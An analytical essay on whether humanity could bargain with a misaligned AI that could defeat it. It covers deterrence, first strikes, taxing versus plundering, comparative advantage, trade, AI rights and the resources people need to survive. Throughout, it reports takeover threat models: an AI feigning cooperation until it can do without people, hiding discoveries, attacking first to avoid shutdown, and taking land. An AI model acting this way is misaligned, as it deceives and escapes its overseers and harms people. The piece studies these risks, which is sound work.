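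Building a superintelligence takes chips and electricity, so an AI on Earth might only need to guard the chip factories and data centres, and could mostly ignore people's homes. Christiano accepts that a weak AI might struggle to be sure people were harmless without killing them. Soares's argument is therefore most convincing for an AI that is strong enough to win but too weak to monitor people easily.

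Shulman seems right about a dominant AI, but this does little for humanity's bargaining position. Such an AI would be so much stronger than people that it could either guard or defeat them with very few resources. If a war would use a trillionth of its resources and guarding people forever would use half a trillionth, humans could bargain for the other half a trillionth. Christiano expects that, with amounts this small, even a slight preference for or against human survival would matter more to the AI than the resources it could save.

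### Threatening to destroy resources

Humans could also try to make fighting less worthwhile for the AI by threatening to destroy things it wanted. This would affect the bargain only if the AI expected them to carry out the threat and couldn't stop them. The threat would also have to be conditional. If the AI expected people to wreck the power grid whatever it did, it would gain nothing by making a deal.

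People who are about to die have little to lose by destroying power stations, so their threat to respond to extermination that way is fairly believable. An AI could avoid putting them in that position by taking resources gradually. Suppose it took 1% of the world's farmland every year. In any given year, people would be better off losing another 1% than wrecking the grid that kept their hospitals and water supplies running. After a few decades they might no longer have enough land to live on, although no single loss had been worth starting a war over. Automating the threat would keep people from backing down, but someone would still have to decide how much lost farmland should trigger it.

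A threat may also give the AI a reason to attack first. Suppose humans could destroy 20% of the resource base in an open war, but a surprise attack by the AI would prevent 90% of that damage. The AI would then expect to lose only 2%, so the threat would add 2 percentage points to the ceiling instead of 20. Nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines because an enemy can't easily find and destroy them in a first strike. Humans would likewise have to hide their weapons, but the AI might understand human computer networks better than humans do.

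Each side's fear of the other can make this worse. In Saklakov's model, humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down, while the AI chooses between cooperating and fighting. If the AI would lose nothing by attacking humans who trusted it, a sensible government would shut it down first. The AI could foresee this and would have even more reason to attack, so no stable peace is possible.

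Some threats would make the AI fear a surprise attack more than others. Humans could benefit from shutting an AI down even if it had done nothing, so the AI can't be sure they would use that power only in self-defence. But they would have no reason to wreck a power grid that both sides rely on unless the AI attacked, because doing so would hurt them badly too. The threat to wreck the grid would therefore make a war more damaging to the AI without giving it much reason to fear a surprise attack. The AI would still have some reason to disable the threat, since that would weaken humans' bargaining position.

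### Could humans destroy enough?

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* proves that if an AI neither needs humans nor cares about them, it will leave them as well off as before only if it would lose more from conflict than from giving them the share they need.

Dillon doubts that humans could destroy so much. He thinks even all the world's nuclear weapons would not be enough against an AI that had spread too widely for anyone to switch it off.

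Another RAND paper, Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), gives some support to this view. It examined extreme measures against an AI that had spread around the world, including a shutdown of the global internet. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the paper found that none was reliable and all could do catastrophic damage to people.

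But those measures were meant to defeat the AI, and a deterrent only has to ensure that the AI would lose a lot by fighting. An attack that left the AI running could still destroy a great deal that it valued. The harm to people would make a government reluctant to act against a minor threat, but less so if the alternative were extinction.

How much the AI would lose by eliminating humans also depends on what it needs. An AI that still relies on today's power and chip industries would need people to keep replacing its processors as they wear out. If its processors last six years and their ages are evenly spread, it would lose a third of them in a two-year halt in production and all of them in a six-year halt. Restarting production could take longer than six years. Lee suggests that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to get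 the factories running again, even with the machines and textbooks intact.

Destroying a small number of buildings could therefore deprive this AI of nearly everything it had, while leaving almost all of the world's farmland, metals and fuel untouched. Dillon's claim doesn't hold for this AI, although he was writing about a much less vulnerable one. The main uncertainty is how quickly an AI could rebuild. Cotra expects that future AIs will either have trained on the skills that chip engineers now learn on the job or work them out by trial and error.

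People could also decide in advance to put an AI's hardware where they can destroy it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a proposal of this kind for rival states. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending encrypted permissions. China would put its own data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country broke their agreement on AI development, the other could destroy its data centres and stop its chips. The proposal is meant to restrain governments, and it would restrain an AI only while the AI ran on those chips and could neither forge the permissions nor seize the sites.

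A widely dispersed AI would be much harder to hurt. If it runs on 1,000 equally valuable sites and humans can reach 50 of them, they can threaten 5% of what it has. If it builds another 9,000 such sites beyond their reach, humans can threaten only 0.5%. The damage would be even smaller if the AI could replace a lost site within weeks.

If the AI then captures the Sun's whole output, humans could deprive it of less than a billionth of its energy by ruining everything on Earth. The share they needed would also be tiny, since they could live on part of what Earth has. In principle, they could still bargain for that part by threatening to ruin an equally valuable part. But they would be threatening their own home, and the AI would have enormous resources to stop them. Dillon's judgement looks right for an AI like this.

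An AI that could see all this would have good reason to cooperate until it had spread out. AI Impacts suggests that people would have some warning, because an AI that wanted to be sure it could survive alone would have to practise making chips and running a power grid. That would be easier to notice than an AI lying about its goals. But the practice might not look suspicious. Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own production as fast as they can, because it will be quicker and cheaper.

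The AI would not have to wait until it could do without people entirely. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AIs takes tens of millions of people. If automation reduced that number to a few thousand, the AI might find enough people willing to help it, or whom it could force to help.

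## Would the AI lose anything by losing human work and trade?

A war would destroy some of what the AI wants. If the AI also killed everyone, it would lose whatever those people would have made for it. An AI that valued their work would have another reason to settle, so humans could bargain for more.

Suppose an AI is certain to win a war against humans, but the war would destroy 1% of all resources and kill people whose future work is worth another 2% to the AI. Letting humans have up to 3%, including any wages it pays them, would then be at least as good for the AI as killing them. If its own machines could do the same work without using more resources, that limit would fall to 1%.

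Human property doesn't raise the ceiling in this way. An AI that killed the owners of a data centre would still get the data centre, unless the fighting destroyed it, but it wouldn't get the work those people would have done later.

### Taxing people instead of plundering them

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2025), argues that even an AI far stronger than humanity would usually have reason not to take everything. The AI in his example wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which humans own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson starts with humans in a strong position and then weakens that position in three steps.

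At first, humans can punish the AI for stealing, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI would like to steal without punishment, but it would rather buy zinc than steal it and be punished. Humans will punish theft if that costs them less than tolerating it. Suppose the AI could steal zinc worth $100. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost $60, the threat is believable and the AI buys the zinc instead. If it would cost $150, humans put up with the theft.

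Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals, each of which controls its own area. If the AI takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival's area, and the AI gets less from then on. A patient AI therefore takes only a little each year, much as a government might keep taxes low so that businesses don't leave. This works only if some rival is less greedy and the rivals don't collude.

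Thompson next considers a single AI with no rivals. Nobody can flee from it, but people who have just lost everything have little reason to produce much the following year. He borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory benefits from its prosperity. An AI with a similarly secure hold might tax people instead of plundering them.

Let S be what the AI gains by plundering everything at once, T what it could collect in tax every year, and s what it could take in each year after the plunder. Let δ be its discount factor. Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Plundering is worth S now and s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI does at least as well by taxing if

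T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose the AI could either plunder 100 units now and take 2 units in each later year, or collect 10 units in tax every year. It will tax if its discount factor is at least 90/98, or about 0.92. With a discount factor of 0.95, taxing is worth 200 units and plundering 138. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 100 units and plundering 118.

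Taxing is a kind of investment. The AI gives up 90 units now and gets 8 more units in every later year, a return of about 9% a year. Thompson expects AIs to be patient enough to accept such returns, because software with backups has no natural lifespan. But even an AI that cared about the distant future as much as the present would do better to plunder if it could use those 90 units to build factories that returned 20% a year. An AI at the start of a rapid expansion might have many investments like that.

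In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs weakly control the same area. The AI would steal any surplus, so people produce only what they need, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay before anyone makes it. People then have a reason to deliver, since the AI would otherwise take what little they have. Thompson adapted this case from Peter Leeson's research on traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

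Whether the AI pays in advance depends on its patience and on what else it could do. Suppose the zinc would be worth 10 units to the AI on delivery, while ignoring humans and doing something else would be worth 8 units now. The AI will pay in advance if it values a unit on delivery at least 0.8 times as much as a unit now.

Thompson concludes that an AI would take everything only if humans could neither punish it nor flee from it, and the AI were impatient.

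People might still be very badly off even if they avoided that outcome. Under a single dominant AI, they would keep only enough to go on producing. Thompson accepts that such an AI might enslave people, but he expects a patient slave-owner to provide food, schooling and healthcare whenever these increased output. If an AI could win a war and then force the survivors to work, it would lose little of their labour by fighting, so their work would add little to the ceiling.

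### What if the AI could use the land itself?

In Thompson's model, an AI that has plundered people gets only what it can take from them afterwards. But it could also put its own machines on their land. Suppose that, in the example above, the machines would produce 15 units a year, while people would pay 10 in tax. The discount factor would then have to be at least 90/85, which is more than 1, so no AI would be patient enough to prefer taxing. The same is true whenever the machines' output, s, is at least as large as the tax, T. When s is larger, greater patience makes plundering even more attractive, because the AI cares more about the future years in which its machines would produce more than the tax.

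Fleeing to a rival AI wouldn't help much either, since it would have the same reason to replace people with machines. An AI also wouldn't pay in advance for zinc that its machines could produce more cheaply, when it could take the mine instead. If human output were worth less to the AI than the land, energy and materials that people use, the ability to punish it would be the only one of Thompson's three protections that still worked.

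The case for payment in advance has another weak point. When Thompson's AI has no rivals, it gains more each year by taking what plundered people have left than by trading with them. In his last case, he assumes instead that trade is worth more than stealing from people who produce only for themselves. This is possible if they have almost nothing. But even subsistence farmers need land to grow food, so an AI that wanted farmland would still have something worth taking from them.

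Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting their air. He suggests that humans could pay it to stop, and that the worse the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But they would have to offer something the AI wanted and couldn't easily take or make for itself.

### Comparative advantage and the price of food

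Thompson thinks human output would be valuable to an AI because of comparative advantage. In his example, an AI is better than people at producing zinc but leaves the work to them so it can use its computing power for interstellar engineering or designing tiny machines.

Comparative advantage depends on what each side gives up to do a task. Suppose an AI's robot can repair 10 solar panels in an hour or assemble 100 batteries. A person can repair one panel or assemble one battery in that time. The robot is better at both, but it gives up 10 batteries for each panel it repairs, while the person gives up only one. If the person repairs panels and the AI gives them five batteries for each, both gain. The person gets five batteries for an hour's work instead of one, and the AI gets a repaired panel for five batteries instead of 10.

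However, the AI will never pay more than 10 batteries for a repair, because at that price it might as well use the robot. The person repairs eight panels in an eight-hour day, which the robot could do in 48 minutes, so the most the person can earn in a day is the value of 48 minutes of robot time. If a robot costs $5 an hour to buy and run, that is $4 a day. If the cost falls to 50 cents an hour, it is 40 cents a day, which won't buy enough food to live on in most places. This is true even though comparative advantage is as strong as before and both sides still gain by specialising, since the robot still gives up 10 batteries for every panel it repairs and the person gives up only one.

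In the situation Thompson describes, robots are scarce, so their time stays expensive. But an AI that can build robots will keep building them as long as each one produces more than it costs, whereas human workers take about two decades to raise.

Feeding people also uses land. Suppose the land that grows one person's food could instead hold solar panels that power a robot for one hour a day. If the robot could repair 10 panels in that hour, and the person repairs 8 in a day, the AI would lose by keeping the person alive, even if the person worked only for food.

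In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky says that arguments from comparative advantage usually assume that everyone's labour will continue to exist whatever happens. Under that assumption, an AI could only trade with people or leave them to work alone, but a powerful AI could also remove them and use their resources. Yudkowsky compares this with the European conquest of the Americas, where the land may have been worth at least as much to the settlers as the labour of the people living on it.

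### Horses and ants

Horses show what can happen to workers when machines become cheaper. Horses could still pull carts as well as before, but cars made that work worth less than the hay, stables and pasture they needed. Since 1890, the number of horses has fallen by about 40% worldwide and about 90% in Europe. Yudkowsky points out that comparative advantage didn't save horses from being slaughtered.

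People have two possible advantages over horses. They can learn new jobs, although that won't help if machines can do every job for less. They also own the land they live on, and landowners can live on rent without working, but they would need some way to make the AI pay it.

Yudkowsky also imagines trying to sell a cookie to the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Even if Arnault values the cookie at more than $77, he won't pay that much if he can buy one for less elsewhere. Likewise, an AI would have a reason to pay people enough to live on only if it couldn't get the same work for less from a machine.

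A common objection to the idea of trading with a powerful AI is that people don't trade with ants. They don't because they can't tell ants what they want, and ants couldn't remember an agreement long enough to keep it. An AI could explain to humans exactly what it wanted. Without those obstacles, ants could do plenty of useful work for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, guarding crops against other insects and finding cracks in places that people can't reach. By one rough estimate, a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, probably for less than a human cleaner would charge.

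This is a good answer to the claim that strong parties never have any use for weak ones. But ants would be worth hiring because they can do some things better or more cheaply than people and their machines. A sufficiently advanced AI might have no such use for humans. Being able to communicate doesn't guarantee payment either. People communicate fairly well with dogs, but usually own them and breed them to be obedient.

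### How much could human work be worth?

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, as a formal version of the argument about ants. Restrepo studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, including physical work through machines they control. Computing power is limited at any given time but keeps growing. The paper isn't about misaligned AI, but it gives an upper limit on what human work could be worth to such an AI.

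In Restrepo's model, nobody can earn more than it would cost to do the same work with computers. If a computer that could replace an accountant rents for $30 a day, an accountant who asks for $31 will lose the job. In a competitive market, people who do the same work as computers earn exactly what the computers would cost. People may also keep some jobs that nobody automates because the computers would cost more than the workers.

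Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, doesn't. He shows that computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because the number of people is limited and any essential task left to them alone would hold back an economy with ever more computers. Comparative advantage therefore doesn't lead to a lasting split in which people do some essential tasks and computers do the others.

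Once they do, the total value of human work is easy to limit. Let Q be all the computing power in the economy, and H the computing power needed to replace everyone's work. If all work is bottleneck work, output is proportional to Q + H. Without people it would be proportional to Q, so the fraction lost would be

H/(Q + H).

Restrepo uses figures of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that people or machines might eventually build. For eight billion people, H would be 8 × 10²⁷, and the fraction lost would be less than one part in 10²⁶. If some work is supplementary, the loss is smaller still. An AI would also save the resources that people had been using, so one part in 10²⁶ is an upper limit on its loss.

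With today's computing power, however, the same formula implies that an AI would lose nearly all output if it lost human work. Restrepo puts the world's computing power at about 10²¹ operations per second, based on an estimate from 2023. Even if replacing a person took only 10¹⁵ operations per second, everyone's work together would be worth about 8,000 times that computing power. Human work would fall below 1% of output only once computers had about 100 times the capacity needed to replace everyone. Replacing everyone might take much less computing power than these figures suggest, because software could do many jobs with far less than a brain uses.

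The limit also applies only once computers can do all bottleneck work. If an AI still needed people for one essential task, such as the engineering that keeps chip factories running, losing them could stop its whole economy from growing. In Restrepo's model, people with skills that computers can't yet replace earn a premium because those skills are scarce. When computers can replace those skills, the premium disappears at once. Humanity's bargaining power could fall just as suddenly, perhaps because of a discovery the AI had kept secret.

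Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in a *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, warn that full automation may come slowly. They cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. For some of these tasks, hiring people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But an AI could do without people once it had automated the essential tasks, and it could leave much of the rest undone.

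The three discussants also think computers might never fully replace athletes, because spectators care about human effort. This probably wouldn't help humanity bargain with a misaligned AI, which might have no interest in human sport. People could still pay to watch one another play, but they would need some other source of income or resources.

Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could produce more by working the old way in a separate zone, and an efficient economy would already have arranged that. He notes that this argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with AI for it. But he expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy, and adds that people would still receive the income from land they own.

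An AI that could take the land would not have to pay that income. It might also be the only employer, in which case it could pay workers much less than the cost of the computers that would replace them. Neil Thompson and his co-authors raise a similar worry about human owners of AI, who might become so powerful that wages no longer reflect what workers produce.

### Would trade pay better than war?

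Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that trade could keep the peace if the law let AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harmed them. Today, a company that discovers its AI has the wrong goals will want to reprogram it or shut it down. An AI that expects this has a strong reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with the following payoffs.

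| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if both held back.

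Salib and Goldstein find that giving the AI a right not to be shut down helps only with certain payoffs. The AI will rebel unless it gets more than 1,000 by obeying humans who exploit its labour. Any gain for the AI reduces what humans get, and they could later be tempted to withdraw the right. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer would both satisfy the AI and leave humans better off than if they let it work for itself.

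Trade is different because both sides gain. A court could enforce a contract in which an AI invented a vaccine in return for computing time, whereas a contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be worthless, because a breach might leave no court to enforce it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking at the start.

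They ignore discounting in this calculation, and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges would be needed. That is true only if the AI is patient. With a discount factor of δ per exchange, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is at least 5,000 only if δ is 0.9994 or more. This is the condition from Thompson's model, with S = 5,000, T = 3 and s = 0. If δ were 0.999, trading forever would be worth only 3,000, so no number of exchanges would be enough.

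How patient the AI must be depends on how often the two sides trade. With one exchange a day, it could value resources a year from now about 20% less than resources today and still prefer to trade, but with one exchange a year, it could value them at most 0.06% less. Salib and Goldstein chose their numbers only to illustrate the argument. In practice, whether the AI would prefer to trade depends on how large the yearly gains from trade would be compared with everything it could seize.

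Peace isn't guaranteed even when trade yields more than war. An AI that expects humans to attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so peace requires each side to trust the other not to attack. Contracts might help build that trust, since each side could watch the other keep many small promises before relying on it for survival.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. This is reasonable evidence that trade can make people less willing to fight. But in these cases neither side could have replaced the other with cheap machines, and shared business interests may also have changed how people felt about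 each other.

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain worthwhile long after AIs are better than people at everything. But they note that cooperation in their model depends on neither side knowing in advance which exchange will be the last. An AI might have a good idea of when that will be. If it expected its own machines to replace human workers after another 1,000 exchanges, it would have at most 3,000 to gain by waiting and 5,000 to gain by attacking now. Humans who knew about its plans would have the same reason to attack first.

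## Would that share be enough to live on?

Barnett suggested that humans might be well off with 0.01% of all resources, though he meant this as an illustration, not his best guess at what they would get. Dillon replied that people would need far more than 0.01% of what exists today. Both can be right if the world becomes much richer before humans have to live on such a small share, and Barnett generally expects that it will.

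Barnett's view is clearer in a comment on Leong's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), an EA Forum post that shared a paper by Leonard Dung. Barnett objected that Dung's term "disempowerment" covered both a future in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but live well and a very different one in which AIs keep them poor and oppressed. He called the first "OK" and more or less the default. Dung answered that he had mainly meant the second, though he considered both significant.

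At today's level of income, 1% would be far too little to support everyone. The world produces about $180 trillion of goods and services a year, adjusted for price differences between countries. If 8.2 billion people shared 1% of that equally, each would get about 60 cents a day, a fifth of the World Bank's $3 line for extreme poverty. If they shared 0.01%, each would get about $2.20 a year.

### How much do people need?

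A human body runs on about 100 watts, which it gets from food. Crops turn only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on them into food, so feeding one person takes far more than 100 watts of sunlight and a lot of land.

A square kilometre of maize with an average yield produces enough calories for about 2,500 people. Feeding everyone on maize would take about 3.3 million km², or a little over 2% of all land. The minimum for survival is higher, since some food spoils, people need somewhere to live, and nobody stays healthy on maize alone.

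People now use far more land than that. Farming takes up 34% of all land and 44% of habitable land, according to figures Dillon cites from the statistics site Our World in Data. Most of that farmland feeds livestock. If everyone ate only plants, farming would need about 10 million km², or 7% of all land. Buildings and roads take up roughly another 1%.

Dillon also estimated that people would need over 5% of the world's land if they lived as close together as in Bangladesh, which has about 1,300 people per km². At that density, 8.2 billion people would occupy 6.3 million km², which is about 4% of all land or 6% of habitable land, so his figure is roughly right. Adding the 34% for farming would count farmland twice, because Bangladesh's density already includes its farms, and the country grows most of its own rice. The figure is therefore mainly an estimate of how little land people could live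 on if all of it were as fertile as the Ganges delta, where farmers often harvest two or three crops a year.

*Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy* (Millward-Hopkins et al., 2020) estimates that a modest but healthy life would take about 15 gigajoules of energy per person per year, or a steady 490 watts. That covers a home at a comfortable temperature, clean water, medical care, schooling, some transport and a phone. For everyone alive today, it comes to about 4 trillion watts, or 4 terawatts (TW). Humanity now uses about 20 TW, or 14 TW after losses in power stations and refineries. The lower figure is the fair comparison, so a decent minimum would take a little under a third of the present supply. The estimate assumes that everyone has the most efficient homes, vehicles and appliances, which would take years to build.

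Mines, quarries, forests and farms supply about 105 billion tonnes of materials a year, or 13 tonnes per person. *Material Requirements of Decent Living Standards* (Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk, 2023) estimates that a decent life requires about 6 tonnes. Dillon stressed materials because people already use almost everything the world extracts. He thought chip factories mattered less, since an AI driving very rapid growth could build new ones fairly quickly if it had the raw materials.

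| | Present use | Decent minimum | What each person would get from 0.01% of today's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 35% of all land | 8% of all land | 1.8 square metres |
| Energy | 14 TW | 4 TW, or 29% of present use | 0.17 watts |
| Materials | 105 billion tonnes a year | 49 billion tonnes, or 47% of present use | 1.3 kg a year |

These are averages, and an average is enough for everyone only if people share equally. The world already grows enough food for everyone, yet about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished and 78% can't afford a healthy diet, according to figures Dillon cites in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*. If an AI conceded exactly enough for everyone to survive, and humans divided it as unequally as they divide resources now, many people would starve.

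### What 0.01% would provide

A 0.01% share of today's land would be about 15,000 km², roughly the area of East Timor. If all of humanity lived there, the population density would be 550,000 people per km², more than 25 times that of Macau. If the land were all maize fields, it could feed fewer than 40 million people and would leave no room for them to live there.

A 0.01% share of the sunlight that reaches Earth is about 17 TW, slightly less than the 20 TW that people use now. Only about half of that sunlight gets through to the ground, and good solar panels convert about a fifth of it to electricity. Humans would end up with just under 2 TW of electricity, half of what a minimum decent standard of living requires, and would have no sunlight left for crops. If they used it all for farming instead, they would have about 50,000 km² of fields and could feed about 130 million people.

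With 0.01% of the Sun's output, each person would have 4.7 TW, nearly a quarter of the energy the world uses now. But people would need energy in a form they could live on, and a Dyson sphere built without regard for humans would leave Earth dark. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes what it would take to prevent this. The collectors would need a gap that moved with Earth, which would be hard to maintain because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does. They would also give off heat, which could overheat Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. Humans entitled to 0.01% of the Sun's output could give up almost all of it in exchange for this work and still keep all the sunlight they have now. But if the agreement specified only an amount of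 energy, the AI could honour it and still let Earth freeze.

The value of other proposed bargains depends just as much on the total resources being divided. *Agenda*, a research plan for making trade with partly misaligned AIs possible, describes a hypothetical AI that offers humans 0.1% of the reachable universe to avoid risking a fight it would almost certainly win. That share would include millions of galaxies. By contrast, 0.1% of Earth's land is about the area of Bangladesh, which holds roughly 2% of the world's people.

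### Needing a smaller share of a larger total

The amount people need doesn't grow just because an AI builds more factories. If total output grows and human needs stay the same, those needs become a smaller share of it. Let s₀ be the share humans need at first and g the annual growth rate. After t years, they need a share of

s₀/(1 + g)ᵗ.

The time it takes for the required share to fall from s₀ to s is therefore

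t = ln(s₀/s)/ln(1 + g).

A 50% share would be about enough to give everyone $30 a day, roughly the poverty line in rich Western countries. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to $90 trillion a year. It would be a big improvement for most of the world, since more than 6.5 billion people now live on less, according to Dillon.

| Annual growth | Years until the required share falls from 50% to 1% | Years until it falls from 50% to 0.01% |
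|---|---|---|
| 3% | 132 | 288 |
| 6% | 67 | 146 |
| 30% | 15 | 32 |
| 100% (output doubles every year) | 6 | 12 |

The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, and at that rate 0.01% of world output would not be enough until the 24th century. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would raise growth to 20–30% a year if people used it everywhere it was profitable. She added that most economists consider even 6% implausible this century. In an EA Forum comment, Barnett gave about 2045 as his median date for AI that meets her definition. If growth jumped to 30% that year and stayed there, the 0.01% share would be enough by about 2077.

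In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect humans in such an economy to be a "tiny elite" living off the work of trillions of AI workers and robots, even if wages fall below what it takes to survive. They call a tenfold increase in output a very conservative estimate. They calculate that if US tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

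A tenfold increase in output would reduce the required share from 50% to 5%, which is still 500 times Barnett's 0.01%. One percent of the larger economy would give each person about $6 a day, which is twice the extreme poverty line but a fifth of $30. Output would have to grow fiftyfold for 1% to provide $30 a day.

*Life after work* also assumes that people own the AIs or can tax them. It compares humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. But Qatari citizens can live off other people's work because their government controls the police and the courts. Humans would have no such control over an AI that could defeat them, so they would get only what it conceded, however much the economy grew.

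### Can everything grow 5,000 times?

For the required share to fall from 50% to 0.01%, the total has to grow by a factor of 5,000. Dillon warned that production of the materials people need would have to grow too, not just measured income. That much growth seems impossible on Earth if people are to keep living there.

If energy use rose from 20 TW to 100,000 TW, it would equal more than half the sunlight Earth intercepts. If fusion plants on Earth supplied that energy, their waste heat would warm the surface by tens of degrees. Extracting 5,000 times as much material would remove the equivalent of more than a metre of rock from all the world's land every year. An economy could also grow by producing things that take little material, such as software, but 0.01% of that economy might not include enough food. For 0.01% of physical resources to be a comfortable share, the AI would have to do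 most of its mining and manufacturing in space.

Barnett (2025) explains in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that land is the hardest resource to expand, because investment can produce more machines and more AIs but not more land. As AIs multiplied, they could bid up the price of land to run computers on, which would make food expensive. He gives about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, though he expects that people could live on other income. His argument is about an ordinary market, where landowners gain when the price of land rises. If the AI could take land instead of buying it, its scarcity would give the AI a stronger reason to do so.

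Barnett's model also makes it possible to work out what the AI would lose by leaving people their land. He writes total output as

Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour (including the work of AIs), K is machines and buildings, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. The exponent c measures how much output depends on land. If c is 0.05, having 1% less land reduces output by about 0.05%. Suppose the AI leaves a fraction f of the land to humans and has the same technology, labour and machines as it would otherwise have had. Its output then falls by a fraction

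1 − (1 − f)ᶜ.

If c is 0.05, leaving humans the 35% of land they use now would reduce the AI's output by about 2.1%. Leaving them the 8% they would need for a plant-based diet and their buildings would reduce it by about 0.4%. So the AI could give up a large share of the land and lose only a small share of its output. An AI that was certain to win a war but would lose 5% of its output by fighting would lose less by letting people keep all the land they use. If fighting would reduce its output by only 0.2%, it would do better to fight than to leave them even the 8%.

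The exponent c = 0.05 is a guess. If it were 0.2, humanity's present land use would reduce the AI's output by about 8%. Whatever the exponent is, adding more AIs and machines doesn't shrink the percentage lost, because it multiplies output by the same factor with or without the land humans use. The percentage falls only if the AI gets more land, for example on other planets, or finds ways to make its output depend less on land.

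### The first few years

Humans therefore need their largest share at the beginning, before the AI has built much or left Earth. Dillon expects that to be also when the AI has the most use for what humans hold. It could use farmland, fuel and metals for power stations or rockets, which would then produce more of everything. Even the pollution limits that people need to stay healthy could slow the AI down. *To a powerful AI* makes the same point about Earth, whose oceans could cool computers and whose rock and metal could become space probes.

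The AI's loss can be measured as a delay. Suppose it reinvests everything it produces and grows by 30% a year. If humans keep half of all resources, the AI starts with half as much as it could have had and needs 2.6 years of growth to make up the difference. If they keep 5%, it needs about ten weeks, and if they keep 0.01%, a little over three hours. An AI racing a rival might well go to war to avoid a delay of 2.6 years, but it would hardly do so to avoid a delay of three hours.

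People could try to get through this period by using less. Rationing could begin at once, but Dillon expects that reducing the area of farmland would take many years. Farmers would have to grow different crops to change what everyone eats, and the most efficient alternatives, such as protein from bacteria that feed on hydrogen, need new factories. The AI might have a selfish reason to help. If people would rather fight than accept too little to live on, and the AI would rather concede enough than fight, then the AI can have any land that people can do without. It might therefore build them food factories in exchange for their pastures.

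Human needs are roughly fixed, and the deal could also reflect that. If humans settled for 0.01% of everything, they would starve at first, although their descendants might be very rich. They would be safer with a fixed amount of land, energy and materials, which would start as a large share of the total and become a tiny one. If output grew 30% a year, half of today's output would be about 0.01% of the total after 32 years. A compromise would give people just enough to survive at first and more later, when the AI could spare it more easily. But people would then be giving up resources now in exchange for a promise, and the AI would become harder to punish each year for breaking it.

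### Supporting only some of humanity

A settlement could also support fewer people. At the decent minimum, 0.01% of today's land could support about 10 million people, 0.01% of today's energy about 3 million, and 0.01% of today's materials fewer than 2 million. Materials would therefore limit the number who could live decently on 0.01% of everything to roughly that last figure, and more than 99.9% of people would have to die or never have been born.

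Humanity could shrink without anyone being killed if people had fewer children, but this would be far too slow. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and getting from 8.2 billion people to 2 million would take about 12 generations, or some 360 years. With 30% annual growth, a 0.01% share could support everyone at $30 a day after 32 years, when most people now under 40 would still be alive. A deal that required a tiny population during the early years would therefore mean letting nearly everyone die, and people would have little reason to accept it unless they expected to survive.

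If the AI conceded a few per cent instead, the choice would be less stark. With 5% of today's materials, about 900 million people could live at the decent minimum. More could survive if they accepted worse conditions, since survival takes little more than food, water, basic shelter and some fuel. Everyone might then live as people in the poorest countries do today. Dillon's objection to hurrying AI development would apply here too.

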